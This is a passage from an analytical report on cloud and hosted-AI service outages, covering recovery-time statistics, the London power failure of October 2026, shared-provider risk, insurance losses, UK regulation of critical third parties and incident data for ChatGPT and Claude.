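The fastest repairs are in the top left corner, whether the machines belonged to one operator or to thousands of customers. But the table explains only the time after diagnosis. Microsoft spent more than three hours finding the cause of the gateway incident, and no repair channel could have shortened that search. The explanation is also plausible but untested, because there are so few cases and they were sorted after the fact.

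Even when a fix cannot be delivered remotely, a shared service is usually easier to repair because there are fewer places to visit and fewer people to persuade. Facebook had to send people to its data centres, but there were few of these, and the people worked for Facebook. CrowdStrike's customers had to reach computers in offices, shops and homes, and each customer had to organise the work with its own staff.

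Software fixes cannot repair damage to buildings. Financial Express (2026) lists major outages from a tracker kept by the company Control Plane. The four completed outages on the list that lasted more than 14 hours all began with power or cooling trouble. One shut down servers in Amazon's Northern Virginia region for 21 hours and 30 minutes in May 2026. Two other Amazon regions, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, were physically damaged in March, by drone strikes according to the tracker. Both incidents were still open on 10 November, and some data stored only in those regions could not be restored.

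### What studies of many incidents found

Famous outages may not be typical, so researchers have also studied incidents in bulk. In *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022) classified 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams by cause, mitigation and whatever had delayed the response. Satarin (2023) summarises their results in slides with the same title.

Bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of the incidents, but engineers ended nearly 80% of all incidents without correcting either. They more often rolled back a change, redirected traffic or added capacity. Correcting code or configuration by hand took significantly longer than a rollback. In 30% of incidents, mitigation was slow even after the engineers knew the cause, because of poor documentation or procedures, or manual deployment steps. A complex cause was the main source of delay in only 7%.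 This suggests better preparation could save a good deal of time after diagnosis, although the researchers could not determine the source of delay in more than a quarter of the incidents.

Other research emphasizes diagnosis more. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a literature survey, covers 11 studies of real failures and lists slow diagnosis among the problems they identify, along with complex dependencies and faulty automation. According to the survey, results from different studies are not comparable because the systems, workloads and measurements differ. A general figure for the share of recovery time that engineers spend on diagnosis would therefore mean little, especially since that share ranged from 5% to 56% in the outages above.

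Talluri and colleagues studied recovery over a longer period by comparing data from between 2007 and 2024 with an older archive of computer failures. The newer data came from operators' status pages, users' complaints and the number of players in online games. The median failure was no shorter than about 20 years ago, and in operators' reports on web services it was five times as long. But long failures had improved. The 95th percentile, the duration that only 5% of failures exceed, was 4 to 10 times shorter than in the older data.

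This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it seems, because the older archive mostly covers hardware and individual workstations. Quickly restarting a workstation is not much like repairing a cloud service that has failed for thousands of customers. Modern services also keep running through many small faults, so the failures that still interrupt them may be harder to repair.

Financial Express reports that Control Plane counted 62 major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January 2020 and 10 November 2026. Of these, 44 happened from 2020 to 2025, or about seven a year. The other 18 happened in 2026, more than twice that average with seven weeks of the year left. Some of the increase may come from more complete records, since old outages are harder to find than new ones. The count ends two days before the Microsoft 365 outage, so it doesn't include that one.

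### Which incidents count, and when they end

All of these samples leave out most incidents, and the missing ones probably differ from those included. Ghosh and colleagues excluded about 35% of incidents because they had no complete postmortem. For his 2025 bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports*, Bunschoten started with 979 public reports from Google and kept the 258 that mentioned a root cause. He notes that Google may also have withheld embarrassing incidents. Talluri and colleagues found that AWS gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events in 2020.

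Users and operators also notice different failures. Talluri and colleagues compared official notices with user complaints and found that complaints accompanied four of GitHub's five major incidents but only two of Amazon's four. Many minor incidents drew no complaints. Users reported failures more often than operators did, but the failures they reported were shorter. Recovery times taken from status pages and from complaints may therefore describe different events.

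The same selection bias affects the comparison between CrowdStrike and the central outages. Public reports rarely cover faulty updates that crash a few hundred computers or central faults that an operator repairs in ten minutes. CrowdStrike's update is one extreme case, so it shows how slow machine-by-machine repair can be, but not how slow it usually is.

Sources also differ on when an incident ends. Google reported that its cloud services were fully available after a power failure in London in October 2026, while some customers' virtual machines were still recovering. Control Plane's figure for the Northern Virginia incident in May covers only the time until most of the service had recovered. Cloudflare's figure for its February 2026 outage is an hour longer than the tracker's.

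In *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (Khaleej Times, 2026), Rayad Kamal Ayub, a cybersecurity consultant in Dubai, said he wanted to see the evidence behind the announcement that Microsoft 365 had recovered. He suggests a stricter test, counting a service as recovered only once it can carry normal demand. A business waiting for an urgent message might also want the email backlog cleared.

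Sources define the early stages of recovery time differently. Tran and colleagues add a stage between detection and diagnosis called triage, in which engineers judge how serious the problem is and assign it to a team. This report counts triage as part of diagnosis. Bunschoten uses "time to detect" for the gap between the introduction of a fault and the incident it causes. By that definition, detection at Fastly took almost four weeks instead of one minute.

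### Why average recovery times mislead

Companies often summarise their recoveries as a mean time to repair (MTTR), which is the total duration of all incidents divided by their number. The mean works well when most values are similar, but a few incidents last many times longer than the rest and can dominate it.

In Bunschoten's data, incidents whose cause had been present for some time took 24.5 hours to repair on average. One of them lasted 1,063 hours, or more than six weeks, and without it the mean falls to 11.7 hours. The two means imply a group of about 82 incidents, in which that one accounts for more than half of the total repair time. Faults that showed up soon after a change had a similar mean of 27.8 hours, which falls only to 25.1 without the longest incident. With the longest incident removed from each group, faults that had been present for some time took less than half as long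 to repair on average as those that showed up soon after a change.

One long outage, at Microsoft 365, also raises the mean for the 11 central outages. Based on the approximate times in the table, the mean time to full recovery is 6 hours and 52 minutes with Microsoft 365 and 5 hours and 10 minutes without it. Leaving it out changes the median much less, from 5 hours and 7 minutes to 4 hours and 48 minutes.

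Changing the definition of recovery has an even larger effect. If the Microsoft 365 outage is counted as ending only when the email backlog was gone, and the AWS outage only when the last Redshift clusters worked again, the mean rises to 9 hours and 13 minutes. The median stays the same because both outages were already in the longer half.

A mean can also hide improvement. Suppose an operator has 20 one-hour incidents and one 24-hour incident in a year, for a mean of about 2 hours and 6 minutes. The next year it repairs 20 incidents in 30 minutes each but has one outage of 48 hours. The mean rises to about 2 hours and 46 minutes, so a manager who looked only at the mean would conclude that the engineers had become slower.

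The median, however, ignores how long the worst outages last. In the same example, it falls from one hour to 30 minutes even though total downtime rises from 44 to 58 hours. An insurer or a hospital would care more about the 48-hour outage than about the 20 short ones. Talluri and colleagues therefore report both the median and the 95th percentile. They chose the 95th percentile instead of the 99th because each service has at most a few hundred failures, so the 99th would depend on only the worst two or three.

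## Dependence on a few operators

Customers of a shared service cannot speed up its repair, because only the operator can reach the machines. They have to wait or switch to an alternative they prepared earlier. When AWS failed in October 2025, ABM Technology Group in Fargo, North Dakota, lost the use of some tools even though it specialises in Microsoft products. "We just waited it out," Zac Paulson, its vice-president of technology, told CRN (*Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, 2025).

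### The London power failure of October 2026

Waiting for a repair is harder when the outage affects people's bank accounts. On the morning of 20 October 2026, one of the three availability zones in Google's London region lost power. The zone's data centre normally draws electricity from two feeds, A and B, backed by batteries and diesel generators. According to Google Cloud, feed B was disconnected for repairs that day, and at 6:53 British time a fault in an underground cable cut feed A.

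The generators should have started within minutes, but their controller measured the voltage on feed B on the supply side of the open circuit breaker, where the line was still live. It never sent the start signal because it detected power that was no longer reaching the building. The batteries ran out, and the zone lost power at 7:00.

Staff switched to a standby supply, which restored power to the data halls at 8:20. Many storage devices had stopped without shutting down properly, so Google checked them before it began letting customers' traffic back in at 11:45. By 13:08, 99.5% of virtual machines were working. The outage lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes, and 78% of that time came after the 80-minute power cut had ended.

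Revolut, a digital bank with more than 80 million customers, was among the worst affected. Its customers could not pay by card, withdraw cash or transfer money for several hours, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* (2026). Customers of HSBC and three banks in the Lloyds group also had trouble. IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026) describes a woman who could not see a transfer from a relative and whose banking app showed that no payment was pending. A family firm that delivers vegetables could not download its orders, and the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales failed all morning.

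The effects also reached people far from London. Kuner reports in *Google Cloud power failure blamed as major European outage continues* that Revolut customers in Spain could not pay in shops and ING customers in Germany had trouble logging in. These people had no contract with Google, and most probably didn't know that their bank relied on it.

### Few providers, and many suppliers that use them

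Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says only AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud can handle the amounts of data that UK businesses need (Khaleej Times' *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026)). In March 2026, the UK's competition authority was considering special regulation of Microsoft and AWS because of their market position. A survey for the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, found that 71.2% of UK cloud providers thought action was urgent (Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026)). Many of those providers presumably compete with Microsoft and AWS, so they have an interest in the outcome.

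Sales figures for the large clouds would understate how many businesses depend on them, because a business may buy from a small supplier that runs on a large cloud. *Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage* (Ali, 2025) reports that Moody's, which models risks for insurers, identified more than 570 service providers affected by the AWS outage of October 2025. Each provider has its own customers, some of whom have never dealt with Amazon.

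This dependence is hard to see from outside. During the Fastly outage of 2021, eBay's main page failed to load for users in some places. The site had seemed unaffected at first because another network, Akamai, delivers that page, but Medina found that Fastly supplied other important parts of it. A monitoring tool that contacted only the main server would have reported that eBay was working.

An operator's own products can also depend on each other. Looker, Google's tool for analysing business data, uses two other Google services to run its programs and store its records. When both had trouble in London, about 45% of Looker installations stopped responding. Engineers restarted part of the system and reduced the share to about 15%, but new problems in one of the two services raised it to about 35%.

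Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, wonders how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. If it does, the bank can lose both suppliers at once.

### A thousand firms, separately or together

Despite this risk, many firms have good reason to use a large provider. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 firms each run their own servers, which work 99.8% of the time and fail independently. Then suppose they all move to one provider that works 99.95% of the time. Each firm would have a quarter as much downtime, but a single outage could affect all 1,000 at once.

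| In an average year | Separate servers | One provider |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime of each firm | 17.5 h | 4.4 h |
| Downtime of all firms added together | 17,520 h | 4,380 h |
| Time with ten or more firms down at once | about 24 min | 4.4 h |
| Time with all 1,000 firms down at once | practically none | 4.4 h |

Every firm gains about 13 hours of working time a year, and total downtime falls by three quarters. The harm to society may not fall by as much, or at all, because an hour of downtime usually does more harm when the alternatives are down as well. If one bank fails, people can pay with a card from another, and if one pharmacy's computers fail, patients can go to the next. When all the banks and pharmacies depend on one provider, an outage there removes these alternatives too.

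Suppose an hour of downtime at one firm does one unit of harm while the other firms are working, and k units when all of them are down. Separate servers then cause 17,520 units of harm a year and the shared provider causes 4,380 × k, so the shared provider is worse for society only if k is greater than 4. For delayed newsletters, k is probably close to 1. For card payments or hospital records, it could be far above 4, because people may have no other way to buy food or get treatment.

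A firm deciding whether to move has little reason to consider k. If a shop's website fails alone, its customers buy from a competitor, but if all shops fail together, many customers come back the next day. The shop may lose less per hour in a shared outage, while its customers are worse off. It therefore has a reason to choose the shared provider even when society would be better off with separate servers.

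When an insurer's customers all depend on one provider, the insurer may receive 1,000 claims on the same day and need the money to pay them all, rather than the fairly steady flow of claims it would receive through the year if they used separate servers. Deloitte India calls this accumulation risk, according to Business Today's *One cyberattack, thousands of claims* (2026).

The example makes both shared services and separate servers look better than they are. The 4.4 hours are an average, and a single outage can last much longer. The Microsoft 365 outage equalled more than five years of downtime at that rate. Separate servers also don't always fail independently. Thousands of organisations that ran their own computers went down together in July 2024 because they all used CrowdStrike's software. Such organisations have the longer downtime of separate servers and can still fail at the same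 time.

### Moving to another zone or region

Customers can prepare for an outage by keeping a second copy of their systems in another of the operator's locations. Google leaves this to customers who use its virtual machines, each of which runs in a single zone. Many of its other services keep copies in several zones and are supposed to switch between them automatically.

Some of these switches worked in London. Bigtable, a database, moved customers without trouble if they had copies in other zones. Dataflow, which processes large amounts of data, sent most new jobs to healthy zones within about a minute. AlloyDB, another database, took up to 95 minutes to begin switching some customers because the notice that should have triggered the switch came late.

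Apigee, a service that manages traffic between programs, keeps three copies of its data across three zones and needs a majority of them to work. For some customers, a configuration error had put two of the copies in the zone that lost power, leaving only one working. Apigee returned errors for 7 hours and 19 minutes. Google has since rebalanced the copies and plans to enforce a limit of one per zone. Customers could hardly have prevented the failure, since Google decides where the copies go.

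Some virtual machines could not move because the other zones were short of capacity. If a service is spread evenly over three zones and one fails, each of the other two has to take on 50% more work. To be sure of having room, a customer must rent 50% more machines than it normally needs. With two regions instead of three zones, it must rent twice as many as it normally needs. Relying on the operator's spare machines is cheaper, but in an outage everyone asks for them at once. Google's engineers gave priority to customers who had reserved capacity in advance.

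A second region protects better than a second zone because it does not share the first region's city power supply or most of its control planes. But London is Google's only UK region, according to Geo News' *Google Cloud outage* (2026). A Google customer that must keep its data in the UK would need another provider as its backup.

### A second delivery network

The Fastly outage allows a rare comparison of customers who had prepared differently for the same failure. Medina's firm measured four large websites from many places around the world. Reddit did not switch away from Fastly, so it came back only when Fastly fixed the outage.

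| Website | Arrangement | Working for most users by (UTC, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Three delivery networks, including Fastly | 10:40 |
| eBay | Akamai for the main page, Fastly for some parts | 10:40 |
| The New York Times | Fastly only, then its own servers | 10:40 |
| Reddit | Fastly only | 10:50 |

Amazon's shop normally spreads its visitors over several networks, so only some visitors had trouble at first. It stopped using Fastly for its main page at about 10:16, but parts of its pages still came from Fastly for about another 24 minutes. The New York Times had no second network and was down for everyone at first. After about 40 minutes, its staff began sending readers directly to the newspaper's servers at Google Cloud. Readers moved over gradually because their computers and internet providers had stored the old address.

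Most readers of The New York Times got the site back only about ten minutes before Reddit's users did, so the switch achieved little that day. Switching helps more in longer outages. A customer that can switch in 50 minutes avoids ten minutes of a one-hour outage, and about 23 hours of one as long as the Microsoft 365 outage.

A site that goes without its delivery network, as The New York Times did, needs enough capacity to serve all its readers itself and is more exposed to attacks. The newspaper went back to Fastly at about 11:30, once the repair had clearly worked.

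### Several clouds

A firm can also run its whole service on two or more clouds. Form3, a British company that processes payments for banks, says it runs on several providers at once (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). In theory, two providers that each work 99.95% of the time and fail independently would both be down for only about eight seconds a year.

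Using a second cloud protects a service only if either cloud can run it alone. Many firms use several clouds because their suppliers happen to use different ones, and this makes outages more frequent unless the firm has a substitute for each supplier. Suppose a firm needs all five of its suppliers to do business, and each runs on a different cloud that is down for 4.4 hours a year. The firm loses about 22 hours a year, because any one failure stops it. If all five suppliers used the same cloud, it would lose only 4.4 hours.

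Even a true duplicate needs a system to detect a failure and redirect traffic, and both copies must have the same up-to-date data. If that system fails for 4.4 hours a year, the firm gains nothing from the second cloud. Such systems do fail, as when Amazon's automatic failover took healthy load balancers out of use in October 2025, and when Teams' automatic move to another gateway helped bring down Exchange Online in November 2026.

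Heath Renfro, co-founder of the security company Fenix24, warns that conventional backups can be of little use when several highly reliable components fail together. He considers removing every weak point too expensive and impractical, and advises firms to find their most important dependencies and test their plans for those (Sky News Arabia's *7 مليارات دولار.. ثمن تعطل "مايكروسوفت*). Asharq Al-Awsat's *عطل «مايكروسوفت» يكلّف شركات التأمين ما يصل إلى 500 مليون دولار* notes that changing providers is also costly because a firm's systems, data and applications are tied to one another.

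The objection that added complexity causes failures is therefore serious, but it applies less to some firms than to others. A payment processor has one essential task, a strong reason to keep doing it and enough engineers to practise switching between clouds. A small shop with a complicated website would probably spend more time maintaining a second cloud than it would lose to outages. There is also little public evidence that these systems work. Form3's statement describes what its system is designed to do, not how it performed when a cloud failed.

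### Telephone, fax and paper

The simplest alternative is to work without computers. During the Microsoft 365 outage, financial traders went back to telephones and fax machines. The stock exchange operator Euronext could not receive email and asked listed companies to phone about urgent matters, according to Newmoney's *Παγκόσμιο μπλακ άουτ στη Microsoft*. British health services used paper records and backup systems, according to the Bulgarian report *Над 7 млрд. долара щети* (2026). British police forces could not receive crime reports online and asked people to call in an emergency.

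These methods kept the most urgent work going but could not replace everything. In Taiwan, one financial company confirmed share trades by fax, while another cancelled a bond repurchase. Manual methods are slow, and someone has to decide which tasks can wait. They can also depend on the system that failed. Matt Saunders of the consultancy Adaptavist said that people can hold meetings by phone, but not easily if everyone's numbers are stored in an offline system (Cuthbertson, in *Microsoft outage is ‘one of the most economically damaging in history’*). In October, Revolut's customers could not switch to cash unless they already had some, because withdrawals had failed along with card payments.

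For most small organisations, a list of phone numbers stored with a different provider is a more sensible first step than a second cloud, because it costs almost nothing and can't cause an outage. Some organisations can also arrange a partial substitute quickly. Air India temporarily rerouted its email in November and reported no effect on its flights, according to Financial Express.

### What the Microsoft 365 outage cost

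Estimates of the cost of the November outage differ widely, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate by | Losses counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson Economic Group | Employers and users worldwide | about $7 billion |
| Kovrr | Insured losses | up to $700 million |
| Morningstar DBRS | Insured losses | $300 million to $500 million |
| CyberCube | Insured losses | under $100 million, at most $350 million |

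Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm, estimated that the outage affected about 420 million people. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) gives the result but not the method. The total is about $17 per person, less than an hour's pay for many office workers in rich countries. That is believable if most people found other work or caught up later. But the firm had already published a figure of about $7 billion while some users still had no service, so the total is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

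The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS also estimated insured losses while the outage was under way. It compared the outage with the CrowdStrike failure, for which the cyber-risk modeling company CyberCube had estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion. Morningstar DBRS considered the Microsoft outage less serious but warned that this could change if it lasted several days, according to Teleborsa's *Blackout Microsoft, Morningstar DBRS stima danni assicurati tra 300 e 500 milioni* (2026).

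CyberCube later gave a much lower figure for Microsoft. It argued that most policies pay only if they explicitly cover accidental failures at an outside supplier, that firms had quickly found other ways to communicate, and that nobody had lost data (Báo Mới's *Sự cố Microsoft 365*). The reinsurance broker Marsh Re also expected a minimal effect on insurers. CyberCube's estimate is probably better than Morningstar DBRS's because the length of the outage was known by then, but none of the insured-loss figures comes from a count of paid claims.

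Many policies also have a waiting period before they pay. Marsh Re puts it at four hours for small companies and 12 hours or more for large ones, according to Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones* (2026). The same policy could therefore have very different results in different places. For a large firm in New York, where the outage began at 11:20 on Thursday morning, a 12-hour wait would have ended at 23:20, and most of the outage's remaining hours fell at night. In Paris, the wait would have ended at 5:20 on Friday morning, before a full working day without email.

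Even after the wait, a firm has to prove that it lost income or had extra costs. The insurance lawyer Andrea DeField asked whether companies had lost revenue or just received it later. A shop that sells through promotional emails may be able to show lost sales, but an office that sent its invoices a day late probably cannot. *You Haven't Got Mail* (2026), the law firm Bracewell's advice to policyholders, explains that cyber insurance was designed for hacking and property insurance for fire and wind, so neither fits an accidental failure at a supplier well.

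If Anderson's and CyberCube's estimates are both roughly right, insurers will pay less than 2% of the total, or about 7% using the upper figure from Morningstar DBRS. Microsoft's customers can ask for service credits, which reduce their bills, but Samuel Mather-Holgate of the financial advisers Mather & Murray expects most businesses to recover little more than that. So although the operator may lose some of its reputation, customers bear most of the cost of a failure that only the operator could have prevented or repaired, which is a strong argument for regulation.

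### What regulators can require

The European Union and the United Kingdom now supervise some of the technology companies that banks depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets technology rules for financial firms and provides for oversight of their critical suppliers. The National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) reports that EU authorities had designated 19 such suppliers by July 2026, and describes the British regime as the UK's version of this oversight.

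In the UK, the Treasury decides which companies are "critical third parties", meaning suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly supervise them. The rules have been in force since January 2025, but the first designations, covering subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, took effect only on 13 July 2026. On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine.

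A designated company must test its resilience, assess itself regularly and report major incidents. It must also keep regulators and customers informed during an incident, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). The regulators can demand information and, where necessary, make and enforce rules for these companies, as Business News Wales' *UK Financial System Strengthened With New Safeguards for Major Technology Providers* (2026) reports. They oversee only the services that are critical to finance.

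Supporters of the regime argue that no single bank can manage this risk. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority, says that one failure can spread through the financial system when thousands of firms share a supplier. A bank can ask its cloud provider about backup generators, but it has little power to make the provider answer, and it does not know how many of its competitors use the same building. Regulators can collect that information from all the firms involved.

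Under the regime, banks remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, even though they cannot inspect or repair most of what those suppliers run. Regulators cannot repair it either, and their supervision does not reduce the number of firms that rely on one provider. Global companies may also face different demands in each country. When the Treasury designated Bloomberg, the company's European director, Constantin Cotzias, said that "a coherent global approach will be key."

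Google had been under the regime for 14 weeks when the London power failure happened, and two of the regulators asked it for more information afterward. An ordinary resilience test might not have revealed the cause, because the controller's error mattered only while feed B was disconnected for repairs. A test would have had to simulate a power cut during maintenance. Google had tested the generators six days before the outage, and the problems it found were the reason for those repairs.

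Regulators could require such tests, along with proof that customers' backup copies are in different zones. Requiring that proof would probably have exposed the misplaced Apigee copies before the outage. Google has begun checking the controllers at similar sites around the world, and staff at the London data centre now practise the revised emergency procedure twice a shift.

The law sets no maximum number of critical suppliers, so the list may grow further, although the government expects it to remain short. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may also need to designate AI companies as banks use more of their services, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

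## Outages of hosted AI models

Companies use hosted AI models to answer customers, write software and search documents. When a model goes down, they have to wait for its operator to fix it, just as Exchange Online's users did. These operators include OpenAI, which runs the models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs those behind Claude. Many of their outages begin in parts that any cloud service has, such as the login system. The main difference from other cloud services is the specialised servers that run the models, which are expensive, easily overloaded and often in short supply.

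### How a request reaches a model

People usually reach a model through a website or app, while programs use an API, an interface for automated requests. Either way, the service first checks who is sending the request and what their subscription allows. If the checking system breaks, nobody can use the model, even if the model is running normally. On 28 April 2026, a fault of this kind made Claude's website unavailable and caused authentication errors in the API for 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026).

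On the Microsoft platform that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, a gateway then receives the request, and a load balancer chooses servers that are healthy and have spare capacity. The load balancer also groups requests into batches and limits how many tokens, or short pieces of text, can be waiting.

The chosen server runs an inference engine, the program that computes the answer. The engine keeps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, in the memory of the server's accelerators, which are chips that do many calculations at once. It writes the answer one token at a time. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every token, it stores intermediate results for each conversation, and these take up more memory as the conversation gets longer.

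Suppose a server has 600 gigabytes of accelerator memory and the model's weights take up 400. If each conversation needs 2 gigabytes, the server can handle 100 at once. If users start sending texts twice as long, each conversation needs 4 gigabytes and the server can handle only 50. An operator who counted only requests would see no increase in demand before the server ran out of memory.

Many services also run safety filters, which check requests and answers for dangerous content. A faulty filter can stop a working model from answering, as happened with Google's Gemini in February 2026. Some services route requests through an outside delivery network, which is why Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 kept people out of ChatGPT.

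### OpenAI's control plane in December 2024

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its video generator Sora were down or badly impaired for 4 hours and 22 minutes. According to OpenAI's report, the company had just installed a program to collect measurements from its server clusters, to help improve reliability. OpenAI manages the clusters with Kubernetes, software that decides which programs run on which machines. The new program made every machine in a cluster send demanding requests to the Kubernetes control plane, and each request took more work the larger the cluster was.

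The load therefore grew much faster than the cluster. If the work per request is proportional to the number of machines, a cluster with ten times as many machines handles ten times as many requests, each taking ten times as much work, so the load is 100 times as large. OpenAI had tested the program on a smaller cluster and seen no problem.

The servers running the models could have continued without the control plane for a while, but they needed it to look up each other's addresses. Stored copies of the addresses hid the failure at first, so the rollout went on. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the program, and it was too overloaded to respond. They shrank the clusters, blocked requests to the control plane and gave it more capacity until they could delete the program. Facebook's engineers had lost their tools in a similar way in 2021.

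Faults in the systems around the models continued to cause outages in 2026. On 2 June, ChatGPT users had trouble logging in for about two and a quarter hours, and users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex got false errors for sending too many requests (OpenAI, 2026). On 25 July, errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the APIs were the company's fourth incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

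In a write-up apparently about the July outage, OpenAI attributes the failure to a configuration update that was incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use. The service could no longer fetch user data, so logins failed. A rollback restored the service, but a second period of errors followed a separate bug in the deployment system. A fault in the release system also prolonged Microsoft's login outage of 2020.

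### Inside one Microsoft platform

Ranganathan and colleagues used Microsoft's internal records to sort the platform's 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 by cause. Microsoft grades incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4. All 156 were grade 2 or an equally serious grade that staff resolve during business hours, so the sample contains no incidents of grade 0 or 1.

| Cause | Incidents | Most common form |
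|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 (60%) | Timeouts |
| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Wrong settings in deployment templates |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Wrong or missing request headers |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Trouble during a rollout |

Most of the timeouts came from long requests. In one case, the front of the service timed out and returned an error, but the inference engine kept running and finished an answer that nobody received. This wastes accelerator time just when it may be scarce, as does answering expired requests in an overloaded queue.

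One remedy is streaming, which sends the answer in pieces as the model writes it so that the connection does not look dead. After Microsoft introduced measures of this kind, one customer's timeout errors fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but Ranganathan and colleagues report similar improvements for other customers.

| How the incident ended | Incidents |
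|---|---|
| Staff only monitored it | 75 (48%) |
| Urgent correction of code or configuration | 44 (28%) |
| Added capacity | 15 (10%) |
| Restart | 14 (9%) |
| Redirected traffic | 7 (4%) |
| Deleted a deployment | 1 (1%) |

Almost half of the incidents ended without a repair because the problem was temporary or the system recovered on its own. Engineers fixed code or configuration in only 28% of the incidents. The share of such fixes was also low at Microsoft Teams.

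In April, a quarter of incidents still took more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation, and in May a quarter took more than about 49. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the increase to manual work, especially urgent fixes, which staff must validate before use. Redirecting traffic or moving work to healthy machines was quicker, but it requires spare accelerators, which they identify as the limiting factor.

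### What the public records show

For *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected 542 incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, had published by 31 August 2024. OpenAI's reports go back to February 2021, Anthropic's to March 2023 and Character.AI's to October 2023.

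| Service | Median time to resolve | Mean time to resolve | Median time between incidents | Mean time between incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.32 h | 3.64 h | 2.04 days | 4.01 days |
| Claude | 0.93 h | 3.16 h | 1.74 days | 4.79 days |
| OpenAI API | 1.23 h | 2.56 h | 1.99 days | 5.64 days |
| Anthropic API | 0.77 h | 2.81 h | 2.09 days | 5.22 days |
| Character.AI | 1.00 h | 3.95 h | 3.94 days | 8.74 days |

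A typical incident lasted about an hour, and operators resolved more than 90% within ten hours. Between 6% and 8% lasted more than a day, which raises the means far above the medians.

Chu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT takes longer to recover than Claude but fails less often. Both the median and mean recovery times support the first claim. The second claim holds for the median time between incidents, which is longer for ChatGPT, but not for the mean, which is longer for Claude. For the two APIs, the order changes on both measures. The data are therefore a poor basis for ranking the two companies.

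The intervals between incidents suggest that failures come in clusters. If incidents happened at random and at a steady rate, the mean interval would be about 1.4 times the median. For these five services, it is 2 to 2.8 times the median, so users probably see several incidents close together and then a quiet period.

These recovery times run from the first notice on the status page to the last, so they differ slightly from how long users were without service. When ChatGPT failed on 10 April 2024, complaints began to rise at about 17:30, but OpenAI did not announce that it was investigating until 17:56. The company identified the problem at 20:39, applied a fix ten minutes later and closed the incident at 20:56. The outage officially lasted three hours, and diagnosis took 2 hours and 43 minutes of that time.

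In most incidents, more than half of the recorded time came after the fix. The period for checking whether the fix had worked made up 68% of the total time for ChatGPT and 55% for Claude. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that fixes are slow to deploy, but staff may also wait before closing an incident. In October 2025, all of Anthropic's services were back at 3:47 UTC, but the final notice came at 5:16, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* (2025). The published times therefore probably overstate how long many interruptions lasted.

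*FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) presents a later collection, which runs to 10 January 2025 and adds the image-generation company Stability.AI. By that date Anthropic had published 225 reports, 84 more than at the end of August, and OpenAI had added 49 over the same period. Anthropic's rate had roughly doubled to about 19 reports a month, which could reflect growing use, more thorough reporting or worse reliability.

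### Failures that happen together

One company's products often fail together. Chu and colleagues found that 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services, while only 8% of OpenAI's incidents affected all four of its services. OpenAI's API also had an outage on 49% of the days when ChatGPT had one. A customer who switches from Claude's website to Anthropic's API during an outage will therefore often find that the API is down too.

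Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between outages at different companies, but their figures leave some doubt. ChatGPT had an outage on seven of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with 11% of days over ChatGPT's whole record. Seven days are too few to prove a connection, and some overlap is expected because both companies have more incidents on weekdays.

### What an uptime percentage means

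Providers summarise their reliability as uptime, the percentage of time a service was available. On 26 August 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed the following figures on its status page for the previous 90 days. The June column comes from the same page on 10 June (Anthropic, 2026).

| Service | 10 June | 26 August | Downtime behind the August figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's website | 98.82% | 99.36% | 13.8 h |
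| API | 99.17% | 99.46% | 11.7 h |
| Claude Code, a programming tool | 99.02% | 99.38% | 13.4 h |

All three improved over the summer, though neither period includes the 3 September outage. Even the best figure is well below the 99.9% that Amazon promised S3 customers in 2017, which would allow about 2.2 hours of downtime in 90 days.

The hours in the table are not necessarily hours without service. Chu and colleagues describe a common industry formula in which a minute of major outage counts in full, but a minute of partial outage, which affects a smaller share of users, counts as only 0.3 minutes:

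uptime = 1 − (major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes) / all minutes

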